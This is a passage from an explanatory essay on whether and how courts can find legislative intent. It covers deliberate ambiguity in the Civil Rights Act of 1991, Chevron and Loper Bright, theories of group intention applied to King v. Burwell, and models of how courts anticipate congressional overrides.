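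Manning's reply also applies to pivotal members. Research can show whose votes a bill needed, but not whether a member's understanding of the bill has any authority because her vote was needed. Rodriguez and Weingast deny that they privilege a pivotal member because she joined last. They say they use her as an "accounting device" for finding the changes that turned a failing proposal into a law. This answer is good when those changes appear in the text, as section 703(j) does, but weaker when the only remaining evidence is what she said she had been promised.

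### When nobody was pivotal

McNollgast admit that it can be difficult to identify the coalition's members afterwards and decide how much weight each deserves. Supporters of the Civil Rights Act, for example, had four votes more than they needed to end the filibuster, so no single senator was decisive. Dirksen led the negotiations, but Bourke Hickenlooper, another Republican, claimed the support of 17 to 20 colleagues. He persuaded the leaders to delay the vote by a day so that the Senate could first consider three more amendments. A judge could reasonably treat either man as speaking for the pivotal Republicans.

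The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which prosecutors charged Yates over his fish, passed the Senate by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 423 to 3. No single member's vote was needed to pass it, so a judge can look only to the committee chairs and party leaders who controlled its progress, and they may never have considered whether it covered fish.

Even when a judge can identify the pivotal member, that member may have had no view on the disputed question, preferred to leave it open, or traded her vote for something unrelated. In the earlier example of the harbour and the airport, Member 1's vote was essential to the airport clause, but she wanted only the harbour from the bill. If the judge has to decide whether the airport may also handle cargo, and this would not harm Member 1's interests, there is no reason to think she cared.

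## Why do legislatures leave questions undecided on purpose?

Legislators sometimes foresee a question, argue about it, and then pass a statute that doesn't answer it. Vague wording can hold together a coalition that a clear answer would split.

Suppose the chamber of 435 members is dividing a fixed sum among the country's farms. A coastal bloc of 145 wants fish farms to get a share, an inland bloc of 145 wants to exclude them, and the other 145 oppose every version equally. The figures show what each version is worth to the first two blocs, compared with no bill.

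| Version | Coastal bloc | Inland bloc | Vote against no bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish farms included | 6 | −2 | Fails, 290 to 145 |
| Fish farms excluded | −2 | 6 | Fails, 290 to 145 |
| Half payments for fish farms | 2 | 2 | Passes, 290 to 145 |
| "Farms" undefined, each bloc 50% sure of winning in court | 2 | 2 | Passes, 290 to 145 |
| "Farms" undefined, each bloc 70% sure of winning in court | 3.6 | 3.6 | Passes, 290 to 145 |

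If the bill leaves "farms" undefined, a court will have to decide whether fish farms count. Each bloc gains 6 if it wins in court and loses 2 if it doesn't, so it will vote yes if it thinks its chance of winning is more than one in four.

If each bloc thinks it has an even chance of winning, the vague bill is worth no more to it than the half payments. If each is 70 per cent sure of winning, both prefer the vague bill. They can't both be right, but each may have sensible reasons for its confidence.

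Blocs can also prefer vagueness without being overconfident. If each bloc would lose support at home worth 1 by voting openly for half payments, the compromise would be worth only 1 to it, while an even chance of winning in court would still be worth 2. A cautious bloc might still take the compromise to avoid the gamble.

Here, both sides vote for the same provision, each hoping it will be read its way, whereas logrolling gives each side a different provision that it wants. Much of the burden falls on other people, since farmers can't plan and someone has to sue. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, argues that Congress writes too many unclear laws because it doesn't bear the full burden of them.

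### Did the Civil Rights Act of 1991 cover pending cases?

Barbara Landgraf made plastic bags at a factory in Texas. A co-worker repeatedly harassed her, and complaining to her supervisor didn't help. The personnel manager eventually reprimanded the man and moved him to another department, but Landgraf resigned four days later. She sued under the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The trial judge found that she had been sexually harassed, but not severely enough to justify her resignation. The law at the time gave her no right to damages, so she received nothing.

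President George H. W. Bush signed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 while Landgraf's appeal was pending. Section 102 gave victims of intentional discrimination a right to damages and to a jury trial. Landgraf could benefit only if the section applied to cases that had begun before the Act passed.

A year earlier, in 1990, Congress had passed a similar bill that expressly covered pending cases. Bush vetoed it, partly because of what he called its "unfair retroactivity rules". The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds.

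The House's 1991 bill started with similar language, but the Senate's version left it out. Two proposals to exclude earlier cases explicitly also failed. Under the final text, the Act would "take effect upon enactment", "except as otherwise specifically provided". Two narrow clauses did exclude earlier cases, one concerning employers overseas and the other protecting one company from a single lawsuit.

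Senators then put conflicting readings on the record. John Danforth, on behalf of seven Republican sponsors, wrote that the Act "shall not apply retroactively". Edward Kennedy replied that it would be "up to the courts" to decide how far it applied to pending cases. He cited *Bradley* (1974), in which the Supreme Court had applied a new law to a pending case. But in *Bowen* (1988), the Court had held that it wouldn't read a statute as retroactive unless the language required it. Each side therefore had a reason to think it might win, as the coastal and inland blocs did.

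Judges also disagreed about whether the Act applied to earlier cases. By April 1992, 49 federal courts had ruled that it did not and 35 that it did, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

The Supreme Court settled the question for section 102 in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), ruling against Landgraf by eight votes to one. Her lawyers argued that because two clauses expressly excluded earlier cases, the rest of the Act must include them. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, doubted that Congress would have decided such an important question so indirectly. He thought it "highly probable" that legislators had "agreed to disagree" and left the issue to the courts. Without a clear instruction from Congress, he applied the traditional presumption that a new law doesn't increase people's liability for what they have already done.

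Justice Harry Blackmun dissented. He thought the text did cover pending cases, and that even if it didn't, the presumption shouldn't protect the employer, because sexual harassment was already illegal. Scalia agreed with the majority's result but thought only the text of a statute could overcome the presumption. He also noted that Stevens had cited a floor statement by Danforth to show that floor statements about the Act were unreliable.

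### What did Congress intend for Landgraf?

If intent means what most members wanted, Landgraf had a good argument, since both chambers had voted for retroactivity in 1990. Stevens accepted that a majority in 1991 might have wanted it too, but he replied that what a majority wants becomes law only through the procedure the Constitution requires.

A judge looking for the bargain with pivotal members would notice that the bill's supporters had needed either Bush's signature or one more senator's vote. Stevens thought that dropping the retroactivity clause had probably helped them pass the 1991 Act. But the clause's absence doesn't show what the two sides agreed to instead. As he pointed out, they might have settled on a narrower rule that covered pending cases but not finished ones.

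The Act's purpose didn't settle the question either. Awarding Landgraf damages would have served the goal of compensating victims more fully, but a legislator could reasonably support damages for future victims and oppose them for past ones.

When Congress leaves a question undecided on purpose, the intent with the best evidence behind it is to let the courts decide. A judge can respect that intent by answering the question with the courts' usual rules, but she can't get the answer itself from Congress.

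The Supreme Court also wanted legislators to have "a predictable background rule". Such a rule makes this kind of silence less useful. If everyone knows that a silent statute won't apply to past conduct, members who want it to apply have little to gain by leaving the question open. Similarly, if courts always excluded fish farms unless a statute named them, the coastal bloc's chance of winning would fall below one in four and it would vote against the vague bill. The two blocs would then need an explicit compromise to pass anything.

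### Avoiding blame

Legislators may care more about how voters see a decision than about the decision itself. *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, by Postell, quotes a well-known account by the political scientist Morris Fiorina. In his account, members of Congress win credit for creating a popular programme in very general terms, and leave an agency to write the detailed rules. When people complain about those rules, members win more credit by denouncing the agency and intervening on their behalf. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

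Legislators can also pass a difficult decision to judges. Mark Graber argued in 1993 that elected officials often invite courts to settle questions that divide their own parties, such as slavery, antitrust law and abortion. George Lovell studied American labour law and found that members of Congress anticipated what judges would do, which in his view let them write laws that were "ambiguous and sometimes deceptive". A member could vote for words that pleased unions, expect judges to read them narrowly, and let the judges take the blame.

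Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, add that legislators on opposite sides can each claim victory as long as courts disagree. Their statistical analysis concerns a provision of a 1995 securities fraud law. To discourage weak lawsuits, it requires investors to state facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. Appeals courts disagreed about how strong the inference had to be until 2007, when the Supreme Court held that it must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

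Disagreement among judges shows that the phrase was unclear, but careless drafting could also have made it unclear. The bill's history is better evidence that legislators left the phrase vague on purpose. The Senate had voted to add an explanation based on one appeals court's decisions, but House and Senate negotiators removed it.

### Or did they run out of time?

Legislators may also write vague laws because precision takes effort. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* suggests that each extra hour of drafting adds less clarity than the one before, so at some point members' time is better spent on other work. Legislators may lack information too. An agency with scientists can work out the safe level of every chemical more easily than a legislature can.

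If legislators leave questions open because they lack time or expertise, we would expect those questions to be technical or unforeseen. If they do so because they disagree, the questions should be easy to understand and already debated. Whether the Civil Rights Act of 1991 applied retroactively was a question of the second kind. Congress had written a clear answer the year before, and members had rejected clear answers both for and against retroactivity.

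The same Act also shows signs of haste. One section had its own clause making it effective on enactment, which the general clause already did. Stevens took this as evidence that the drafters hadn't paid much attention to how these clauses fitted together. Hurried drafting and deliberate silence can therefore occur in the same statute, even on the same subject. Hernicz (1993) complained more generally in *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* that the Act gave courts too little guidance on its terms and goals.

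Broader evidence supports both explanations. According to Bressman, in *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation*, Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter interviewed congressional staff, who confirmed that legislators use deliberate ambiguity to reach agreement. For the other explanation, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegates more to agencies on complex subjects. They also found that it delegates less when the other party holds the presidency, which is hard to explain if members want only to escape blame. Members who also care about the policy have a reason to consider who will decide it.

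### When an agency fills the gap

For forty years, courts treated an unclear statute as permission for an agency to choose any reasonable reading, which they then had to accept. This rule came from *Chevron* (1984), a case about whether the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole factory as one source of pollution. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, suggested that Congress might have wanted the agency to decide, might not have thought about the question, or might have been unable to form a majority for either answer. "For judicial purposes," he wrote, "it matters not which of these things occurred."

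Critics called this presumption a fiction, because Congress might have wanted judges to resolve the uncertainty. Bressman replied that it was a reasonable fiction, since studies of Congress suggest that members do think about who will interpret their words. The studies show that some ambiguity is deliberate, but not that all of it is. Legislators who are deliberately ambiguous also don't always intend an agency to resolve the question. Kennedy, for example, expected the courts to decide whether the 1991 Act covered pending cases.

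In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, because the statute didn't clearly authorise making them pay. Roberts held that ambiguity in a statute doesn't by itself give an agency the power to decide what it means, so judges must find the best reading themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable".

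Two decisions from 2025 show how courts apply this distinction. In January, a federal appeals court considered whether the stricter rules for telephone companies also covered broadband companies. Under *Chevron*, courts had let the Federal Communications Commission change its answer. This time, the judges decided for themselves that the rules didn't apply.

In May, the Supreme Court considered the "detailed statement" of environmental effects that Muskie and Jackson had agreed on in 1969. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a particular statement needs, because that decision calls for the agency's judgement.

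*Loper Bright* may also have changed the effect of older bargains. Members who left a term unclear while *Chevron* was in force could have been counting on an agency to interpret it, perhaps under a president of their own party. A judge will now interpret it instead, and those members might not have voted for the bill on those terms.

### Does Congress make the major decisions itself?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts may require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Three justices relied on the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case. Barrett has defended it as common sense about language. In her view, Congress normally makes major policy decisions itself, so a reasonable reader wouldn't expect it to delegate them in vague words.

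Critics doubt that Congress behaves like this. If members delegate to avoid blame, they have the most reason to do so on major questions, which are often the most controversial. In a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch gave the example of a sex offender registration law that let the Attorney General decide how to treat people convicted before it passed. He wrote that members couldn't agree and "found it expedient to hand off the job to the executive".

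Postell thinks the doctrine is partly right, because Congress rarely gives power away completely. It controls agencies' budgets, questions their officials and sets procedures that help interested groups influence agency decisions. Barrett compared Congress to parents who give a babysitter a credit card and tell her to make sure the children have fun. Postell adds that these parents also make the babysitter consult other parents and report back.

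But such controls don't show that Congress withheld the power, because Congress can delegate a power and still require regular reports on its use. Postell himself accepts that Congress's intentions vary from statute to statute, and that many members probably didn't know how the controls worked in practice. This is a good reason to examine each statute's history before assuming that Congress kept a major decision for itself.

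### A choice rather than a cycle

In the fish farm example, when each bloc is 70 per cent sure of winning in court, no majority prefers another option to the vague bill. There is no voting cycle, yet the legislature still has no intent about whether fish farms should share the money. The two blocs have enough votes to pass half payments, but they choose to leave the question open.

When preferences cycle, there may be no answer that a majority would keep, even if every member wants the question settled. When members leave a question open on purpose, they choose to have no collective intent on it. A judge who claims that Congress secretly meant to include fish farms, or to exclude them, gives one bloc a victory it couldn't have won in an open vote.

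## Can a legislature have an intention that its members do not share?

If members never thought about a question, or agreed to leave it open, adding up their views won't give a judge an answer. Some theorists argue that the legislature may still have intended a particular answer, because its intention isn't the sum of its members' intentions. Others still use the word "intent" but don't mean anyone's state of mind. A dispute over five words in a health insurance law shows how much each approach can help a judge.

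The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created health insurance marketplaces called exchanges. It encouraged each state to set one up and directed the federal government to do so in any state that didn't. Another section gave tax credits to people who bought insurance through an "Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states did not set up their own exchanges, and it was unclear whether people there could get the credits. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could.

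### The least a legislator must intend

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that everyone who votes for a bill intends at least to make law that people will understand by the "conventions prevailing at the time". A member can intend this without reading the bill. Congress could therefore have intended to pay credits in every state even if few members had considered the question.

Raz thought people normally mean what they say, so a judge can find out what legislators intended by working out what their text means. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects to looking for any intention beyond the text, because members of a large assembly have different aims and the text is the only thing they have all voted on. Each member assumes the words will mean the same to the public as they do to her, and Waldron thinks no further intention is needed.

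Readers often need to know what a speaker is trying to do before they can tell what she is saying. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires the President to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, and the quoted words don't exclude that declaration, yet everyone agrees that it doesn't count. Readers exclude it because they can see that Congress was trying to stop presidents from fighting new wars without its approval.

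The prevailing conventions must therefore include a way to infer what Congress was trying to do. In *King*, the justices disagreed about how to apply them. Two members of Congress could both have wanted judges to follow the prevailing conventions while disagreeing about whether "the State" excluded the federal government. Raz's minimal intention gives a judge a reason to look for the text's meaning, but it doesn't help her choose between these readings.

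### What a reasonable reader would conclude

Textualists rely on objectified intent, the intent a reasonable reader would attribute to the enacted text, whatever the legislators had in mind. Scalia described it as what "a reasonable person would gather from the text of the law", read alongside the rest of the law. Manning adds that this reader knows the relevant social and linguistic conventions.

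Manning presents objectified intent as a way to make sense of words enacted by a body that has no actual intentions, not as anyone's actual intent. It could match what members want if they all wanted judges to read statutes this way. But as Doerfler points out, many members have publicly urged judges to consult legislative history, so they evidently want something else. Objectified intent is better understood as a standard for reading statutes than as a finding about what legislators intend.

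Both sides in *King* could appeal to this standard. Scalia, in dissent, thought it obvious that an exchange established by the federal government wasn't "established by the State". Roberts, writing for the majority, read the phrase together with the rest of the Act. If it covered only state exchanges, other sections would have required the federal government to run exchanges where nobody was eligible to shop.

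When evidence of how people use words clearly favours one reading, Manning would give it priority over evidence of policy. The War Powers example makes this difficult, because readers can't always separate the two kinds of evidence. A judge who looks for objectified intent still has to decide how much a reasonable reader takes into account, and that choice decided *King*.

### The plan in the bill

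Two people can sometimes jointly decide on something that only one of them had in mind. Soames (2023) imagines two business partners, Smith and Jones, who tell their employee Mary to ship goods on the *Peerless*. Two ships have that name, and each partner is thinking of a different one. Only the ship Jones has in mind appears in the published list of licensed ships. Soames thinks that if the firm's employees normally act on the best available evidence, the partners have told Mary to use the listed ship. Smith is thinking of the other one, but he also intends the goods to go on the only *Peerless* in the list.

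The legal philosopher Richard Ekins is more cautious about such a firm. He argues that because the partners are equals, they normally have a joint intention only if they agree. They could adopt a rule that commits each of them to the other's reasonable misunderstandings. But if their rule requires both to sign Mary's instructions, the signatures may simply record a true agreement.

Unlike this firm, a legislature has a rule for acting when its members disagree. Ekins built a theory of legislative intent on this difference in a 2012 book. According to Brand's review of the book, also titled *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Ekins treats legislating as a joint act of all the members, including those who vote no. They share a standing intention that a bill should become law if it gets enough votes. This intention outlasts any particular membership because new members join a project already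 under way, as Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* notes.

What the legislature intends on a given occasion is "the plan that the bill sets out for the community", a phrase quoted in New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*. Anyone can read the bill before the vote, and it means what a reasonable sole legislator would have meant by it. Sceptics often object, as *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* notes, that most legislators vote as their party tells them without having read the bill. On Ekins's account, these members still help adopt the plan, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it is still a party to it.

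This account explains well how a legislature can decide things that most of its members don't know about, but it is less helpful when the plan itself is unclear. A reasonable sole legislator might have offered the credits in every state so that more people could afford insurance. Or she might have reserved them for states that ran their own exchanges, to persuade states to do so, as the challengers in *King* argued. Ekins insists that a legislature chooses means as well as ends, so a judge who follows him can't simply pick the reading that gets more people insured.

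Brand makes a more general version of this objection. Ekins works through difficult cases by relying on the structure of the law, its practical effects and good policy. Any careful lawyer might use those arguments, and attributing them to the legislature afterwards adds nothing. Brand suggests looking instead at the members who voted for the bill and had thought about the disputed situation, and adopting the view most common among them, even if fewer than half held it. If no view was shared, he accepts that intent can't help. His method is more informative when it works, but it requires counting individual members' views, which Ekins wanted to avoid.

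### Bills with many authors

A bill written by many people is also hard to read as one person's plan. Senate leaders, for example, combined two committees' bills to make the Affordable Care Act. Doerfler explains that attributing each part of a bill to whoever wrote it, and each amendment to its sponsor, doesn't work because an amendment can change the meaning of a clause its sponsor never touched, and nothing requires the sponsor and the committee to agree on the result. Doerfler compares the bill to a screenplay. If a studio hires a second writer to change the ending, the audience will understand the early scenes differently, even though nobody has altered them.

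Omnibus bills are even harder to read as a single plan. The law that ended the 2025 shutdown dealt with both farm programmes and senators' phone records, which no reasonable sole legislator would have seen as parts of one plan. A judge could treat such a law as several plans that passed together. But in the harbour and airport example, most members opposed each project, so treating the projects as separate plans leaves out the bargain.

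Ferejohn, in *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, expects less unity from a statute. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that to intend something is to adopt a partial plan. Someone who intends to give a paper in Boston in October may not yet know whether she will fly or take the train, but her intention gives her a reason to write the paper and buy a ticket. Ferejohn sees a statute as a partial plan of this kind, which legislators, officials and judges fill in later.

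Bratman's own account of shared plans requires participants to fit their individual plans together. Ferejohn doubts that this is realistic for a legislature, since the minority may want the plan to fail. He prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that a group can form an intention through something like an agreement. Two people who fall into step can agree to walk together without speaking, and a legislature can reach a similar agreement by voting under rules its members recognise. The plan then belongs to the whole legislature and gives even members who opposed it some reason to make it work.

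Ferejohn allows for conflicting plans. A legislature might subsidise tobacco farmers and discourage smoking because its members value both rural life and public health. He also recognises that the same partial plan can serve two goals that would complete it differently. A judge would complete the plan by paying the credits everywhere if the exchanges were meant to make insurance affordable, but not if the credits were meant to reward states for running exchanges. Ferejohn's theory explains why the argument over the plan's goal continues after the vote, but doesn't resolve that argument.

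### When the group accepts the reasons but not the conclusion

A group can also contradict itself when it votes on reasons. Suppose a legislature of three is deciding whether to pay credits on federal exchanges. Each member would support the credits only if insurance markets would fail without them and the budget could cover the cost.

| | Would markets fail without credits? | Can the budget bear the cost? | Pay the credits? |
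|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for paying the credits and a majority also votes against paying them. This is the discursive dilemma, which Ferejohn illustrates with a similar example about pensions. Unlike a voting cycle, it can occur with only two options, because the conflict is between the group's judgements rather than between rankings.

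The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it adopts procedures that keep its judgements consistent. One such procedure is to vote only on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows. The legislature would then pay the credits, although two of its three members oppose paying them.

With a third condition, the group could decide something that every member opposes. Suppose the members also require that federal officials be able to run the scheme, and each member rejects a different one of the three conditions. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the group pays the credits, although all three would have voted against paying them. If the members have accepted this procedure, it makes sense to say that the group has an intention none of them shares.

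Ferejohn shows that members who care more about the result can defeat the procedure. In the example with two conditions, suppose they vote first on whether markets would fail, and a majority says yes. Member 2 then sees that the credits will pass if he votes honestly on the budget, so he votes no and the legislature rejects them. If the budget vote comes first, Member 1 changes her answer about the markets instead. The credits fail either way, but the official reason is the budget in the first case and that markets would survive in the second. A judge who trusted the record would rely on a reason that a majority never believed.

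Legislatures rarely use such a procedure. Congress votes on bills and amendments, and members can support the same text for incompatible reasons. Ferejohn thinks legislatures should still try to make their decisions coherent, because people subject to the law deserve an explanation of it. Members could take informal votes and reconsider their views until their judgements were coherent. But there are usually several ways to make judgements coherent, and he offers no general rule for choosing among them.

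Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, argue that a legislature can be an agent without voting on its reasons. Everyone at a university might hold the same political opinion without the university holding it, if the university has never adopted that opinion through its procedures. A legislature likewise has its own "rational point of view", which consists of the commitments it has made through its procedures over time. What it intends by a statute depends on how the statute fits with those commitments, so its intention can differ from what any legislator thinks or knows.

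This approach supports the majority in *King*, because paying the credits everywhere fits better with the rest of the Act. But an agent has to address its inconsistencies at least some of the time, and Collins and Tan don't specify how often. Congress does repeal and amend laws that conflict, but judges do much of the work of reconciling statutes. So if a judge finds a coherent set of commitments, it may be the work of earlier judges as much as that of Congress.

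### An author who doesn't exist

Doerfler agrees that groups can have intentions and that social choice theory addresses the wrong question about them. Two strangers walking side by side through a park may want the same thing, but they aren't taking a walk together. Members of a group also don't need to have thought about everything the group intends. If a company's chief lawyer decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle it, even if nobody else there has heard of the case, because its members share a plan to leave such decisions to her.

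Congress has no comparable plan, according to Doerfler. Members let colleagues and staff draft bills, but they don't agree to accept the drafters' understanding of the text. Members often contradict a sponsor's explanation during floor debate. Doerfler also cites Senator Mike Lee's complaint in 2013 that the Senate was debating a gun bill before any senator had seen its wording. If Lee had been willing to accept whatever the sponsors meant, he would have had less reason to insist on seeing the wording.

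One exception is that Congress has enacted definitions that apply across federal law, including one under which "person" normally covers companies. A bill's preamble can also commit Congress to a purpose, and the 2025 funding law went further by giving official standing to an explanatory statement. Congress usually doesn't adopt a meaning or delegate an explanation by formal vote, but these examples support Doerfler's argument by showing that it can when it wants to.

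Doerfler concludes that Congress intends to enact its texts but rarely intends anything more. Yet readers can't understand a statute without attributing aims to somebody, as the War Powers example shows. He therefore recommends treating intent as a useful fiction. In a game of cops and robbers, "Mary has a gun" can be correct when Mary is holding only a twig. Similarly, a claim about what Congress intended is correct if one would make the same claim about a single, generic author who wrote the same text in the same context.

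Doerfler applies the test to the exchanges in three stages. A reader who looks only at the neighbouring sections sees a contrast between state and federal exchanges, and would probably think the author meant state exchanges alone. The rest of the Act makes that reading much less plausible. The public debate makes it less plausible still, because supporters had repeatedly described the reform as a stool with three legs: everyone had to buy insurance, insurers couldn't turn away sick people, and the government would help those who couldn't afford to pay. Without the credits, the third leg would be missing. A reader who knew all this would conclude that the author had made a slip.

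The fiction alone doesn't determine how much the reader should know. Doerfler argues that a statute is a conversation between legislators and the people it governs, so its context includes only what both can reasonably be expected to know. A professor can't announce that an exam is due on "the special day" and expect her students to know she means her wedding anniversary. For a law that applies to the general public, he thinks newspaper and television reports belong in the context at least as much as a Senate committee's report does.

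Doerfler's view gives the judge more guidance than Raz or Ekins does, but the guidance comes mainly from an idea of fair notice. On his view, the correct answer will sometimes be that the text is unclear. In *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), a case about milk prices around Boston, the Supreme Court relied on a House report and discounted a conflicting discussion on the Senate floor. Doerfler thinks that the public had no reason to prefer one to the other, and that the statute therefore did not settle the question.

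### Holding legislators to their explanation

Legislative history might still matter even if it isn't evidence of anyone's intent. Bell (1999), in *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent*, argues that a legislature has a duty to explain its laws to the public without misleading people about them. Members should therefore consider the official explanation when they vote, and judges can treat members as having accepted it along with the text. He limits this explanation mainly to committee reports and the statements of floor managers.

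He imagines a city that bans motor vehicles from a park after cars and motorcycles have hit pedestrians on its roads. The committee's report and its chair's speech discuss only these accidents. Two supporters say that the ban will also remove a war memorial made from a jeep, and two others want it to cover motor boats. Bell compares how three kinds of judge would decide:

| What the judge looks for | Jeep memorial | Motor boats |
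|---|---|---|
| Dictionary meaning of the text | Must go | Allowed |
| Members' actual intent | Can stay | Probably banned |
| Text and official explanation | Can stay | Allowed |

The judge in the second row suspects that most members didn't want to remove the jeep, and no official statement contradicts the two supporters who mentioned boats. The judge in the last row ignores all four supporters, because none of them was speaking for the council. The ban's official purpose was to prevent accidents on the roads, which neither a stationary jeep nor a boat can cause.

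Bell's approach doesn't require members to have agreed with the explanation or even to have read it, so it avoids most of the sceptics' objections. But Manning's reply still applies, because members voted only on the text, and a duty to consider an explanation isn't a decision to enact it. A committee's majority can also use its report to claim something it couldn't get into the bill, as congressional staff have admitted. A judge who follows Bell might give effect to that claim but would treat an opponent who disputed it in debate as an unofficial speaker.

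For the exchanges, this judge would ask how the committees and floor managers had explained the credits. If they said the credits would help anyone who couldn't afford insurance, that would favour paying the credits everywhere. But they could have said this without considering whether the credits depended on who ran the exchange, in which case their explanation would leave the question as open as the text does.

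## Should a statute follow the legislature that passed it or today's?

Under the theories discussed so far, a judge looks for the intent of the legislature that passed the statute. By the time a case reaches court, many of that legislature's members may have left, and only the current legislature can correct the judge.

Suppose Congress moved the pollution law from 10 to 55. It had the same 100 members as before, and the president was at 30. Members 33 to 100 preferred the new law, which made 68 votes, one more than they needed to override his veto. A court that would prefer the law at 20 then has to interpret an unclear clause.

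If the court puts the law at 20, Congress can move it as far as 48 over the president's veto, because member 34 is equally far from 20 and 48. If the court puts it at 34, no change can pass, since 34 is at the edge of the gridlock interval. So the court settles on 34. Yet 56 of the 68 members who passed the law would have chosen 55 over 34, and none of them has left or changed her mind.

If a president at 50 then took office, he would sign bills that his predecessor would have vetoed, and tightening the law would take only 60 votes, including member 41's. The court would have to move its interpretation back to 41, which would change the clause's meaning even though Congress hadn't changed its words.

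### What the court knows about Congress

Brian Marks developed one of the first formal models of how Congress responds to court decisions in the late 1980s. In his model, a court decides a case, a committee chooses whether to send out a bill in reply, and the full chamber votes on any bill it receives. Members of Congress know what the others want, and the court doesn't consider how they will respond. Marks showed that a committee can protect a decision most members dislike by not sending out a bill.

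In 1992 John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast added courts that look ahead to how Congress will respond. The court moves first, Congress decides whether to override it, and each knows the other's preferences. One of their courts, the "naive textualist", follows the enacting legislature as closely as possible and ignores the political consequences, according to a passage that Schwartz and colleagues quote. It follows the policy those legislators wanted, so it needn't be textualist in the usual sense. The table compares it with two courts that look ahead, and adds a law that an earlier, stricter Congress enacted at 70.

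| Kind of court | Law enacted at 55 | Law enacted at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 55 | Reads it as 70, and Congress can move it to 50 |
| Loyal to the enacting Congress, but looks ahead | 55 | 60 |
| Wants 20, and looks ahead | 34 | 34 |

If a court reads the second law faithfully, today's members have a reason to loosen it, and member 60 would accept anything down to 50. A court that wants to preserve as much of the old policy as possible should therefore read the law as 60.

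Schwartz and colleagues explain why Congress sometimes overrides courts, which it would never need to do if courts looked ahead and knew everything. In their model, Congress learns how much it cares about an issue and roughly how hard an override would be, then passes a vague or detailed statute. After the Court chooses a policy, Congress learns exactly how hard an override would be and decides whether to override.

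The Court knows which policy the pivotal member likes best. If it also knew how much she would lose by overriding it and by accepting a policy away from her ideal, it could work out how far to go. If she loses 6 by overriding and 1 for each unit of distance, the Court can safely move 6 units from her ideal. If she loses 2 per unit, it can move only 3. When the Court is unsure of these amounts, it has to weigh a policy it likes better against a greater risk of an override, which would lose it everything.

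In the paper's numerical example, Congress's ideal policy is 0 and the Court prefers one well above that. A Congress that cares a lot and can easily override the Court gets a policy of 0.70 if it passes a detailed statute. If it doesn't, the Court assumes Congress is less determined and chooses 0.88, which raises the chance of an override from about 42 to 57 per cent under the paper's formulas.

Schwartz and colleagues conclude that an old statute's legislative history is of little use to the Court once Congress has changed, and that later history should take precedence. They call it "foolhardy" for the Court to be a naive textualist, because Congress would overturn its decisions more often. But that risk is a reason for the Court to anticipate how today's Congress would respond only if overrides are bad, and an override lets today's legislators change the law openly, with their votes on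 record.

### How Congress overrode *Grove City*

Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, took no money directly from the federal government, but some of its students had federal grants. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 banned sex discrimination in "any education program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance". The college refused to sign a form promising to comply, and the Department of Education moved to cut off the grants. The government didn't claim that the college had discriminated.

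In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal grants to students were assistance to their college. But six justices held that the "program" receiving the assistance was only the college's financial aid program, so Title IX didn't cover, for example, its sports teams. Officials had previously applied the law to whole institutions, though the Reagan administration argued for the narrower reading. Laws against discrimination by race, age and disability used similar words, so the decision threatened to narrow them too.

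That June, the House voted 375 to 32 to reverse the decision. Opponents stopped the bill in the Senate, which Republicans controlled. Later attempts also stalled, partly over whether the new law would make religious institutions pay for abortions.

Democrats won the Senate in 1986. In January 1988 the Senate passed the Civil Rights Restoration Act by 75 to 14, after adding an amendment from John Danforth under which Title IX wouldn't require anyone to provide or pay for an abortion. The Act defined "program or activity" to cover all of a college's operations if any part of the college receives federal money. The House agreed by 315 to 98. Reagan vetoed the bill on 16 March, and six days later both chambers overrode him, by 73 to 24 in the Senate and 292 to 133 in the House.

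The Court's reading remained law for four years, even though over nine-tenths of the House members who voted had rejected it. This fits Marks's model well, but it doesn't show that the justices were exploiting the deadlock, since they may simply have thought that "program" meant something smaller than a college.

Congress presented the Act as a restoration of the earlier reading. But members in 1988 were in no better position than a judge to know what Congress had intended in 1972, and they had to accept a new condition on abortion to pass the bill. A judge who reasons that Congress can always correct her mistakes overlooks the concessions a correction may require.

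### Do judges adjust to the current legislature?

In 1992 Pablo Spiller and Rafael Gely studied the Supreme Court's labour decisions from 1949 to 1988 and concluded that Congress's preferences influenced them. The political scientist Jeffrey Segal disagreed in 1997. He examined individual justices' votes in statutory cases from 1947 to 1992 to see whether justices voted differently when their own views fell outside the range Congress would tolerate. He ran tests under several assumptions about who in Congress was pivotal, and found signs that justices adjusted their votes in some tests but not in most. He concluded that justices overwhelmingly vote for what they prefer.

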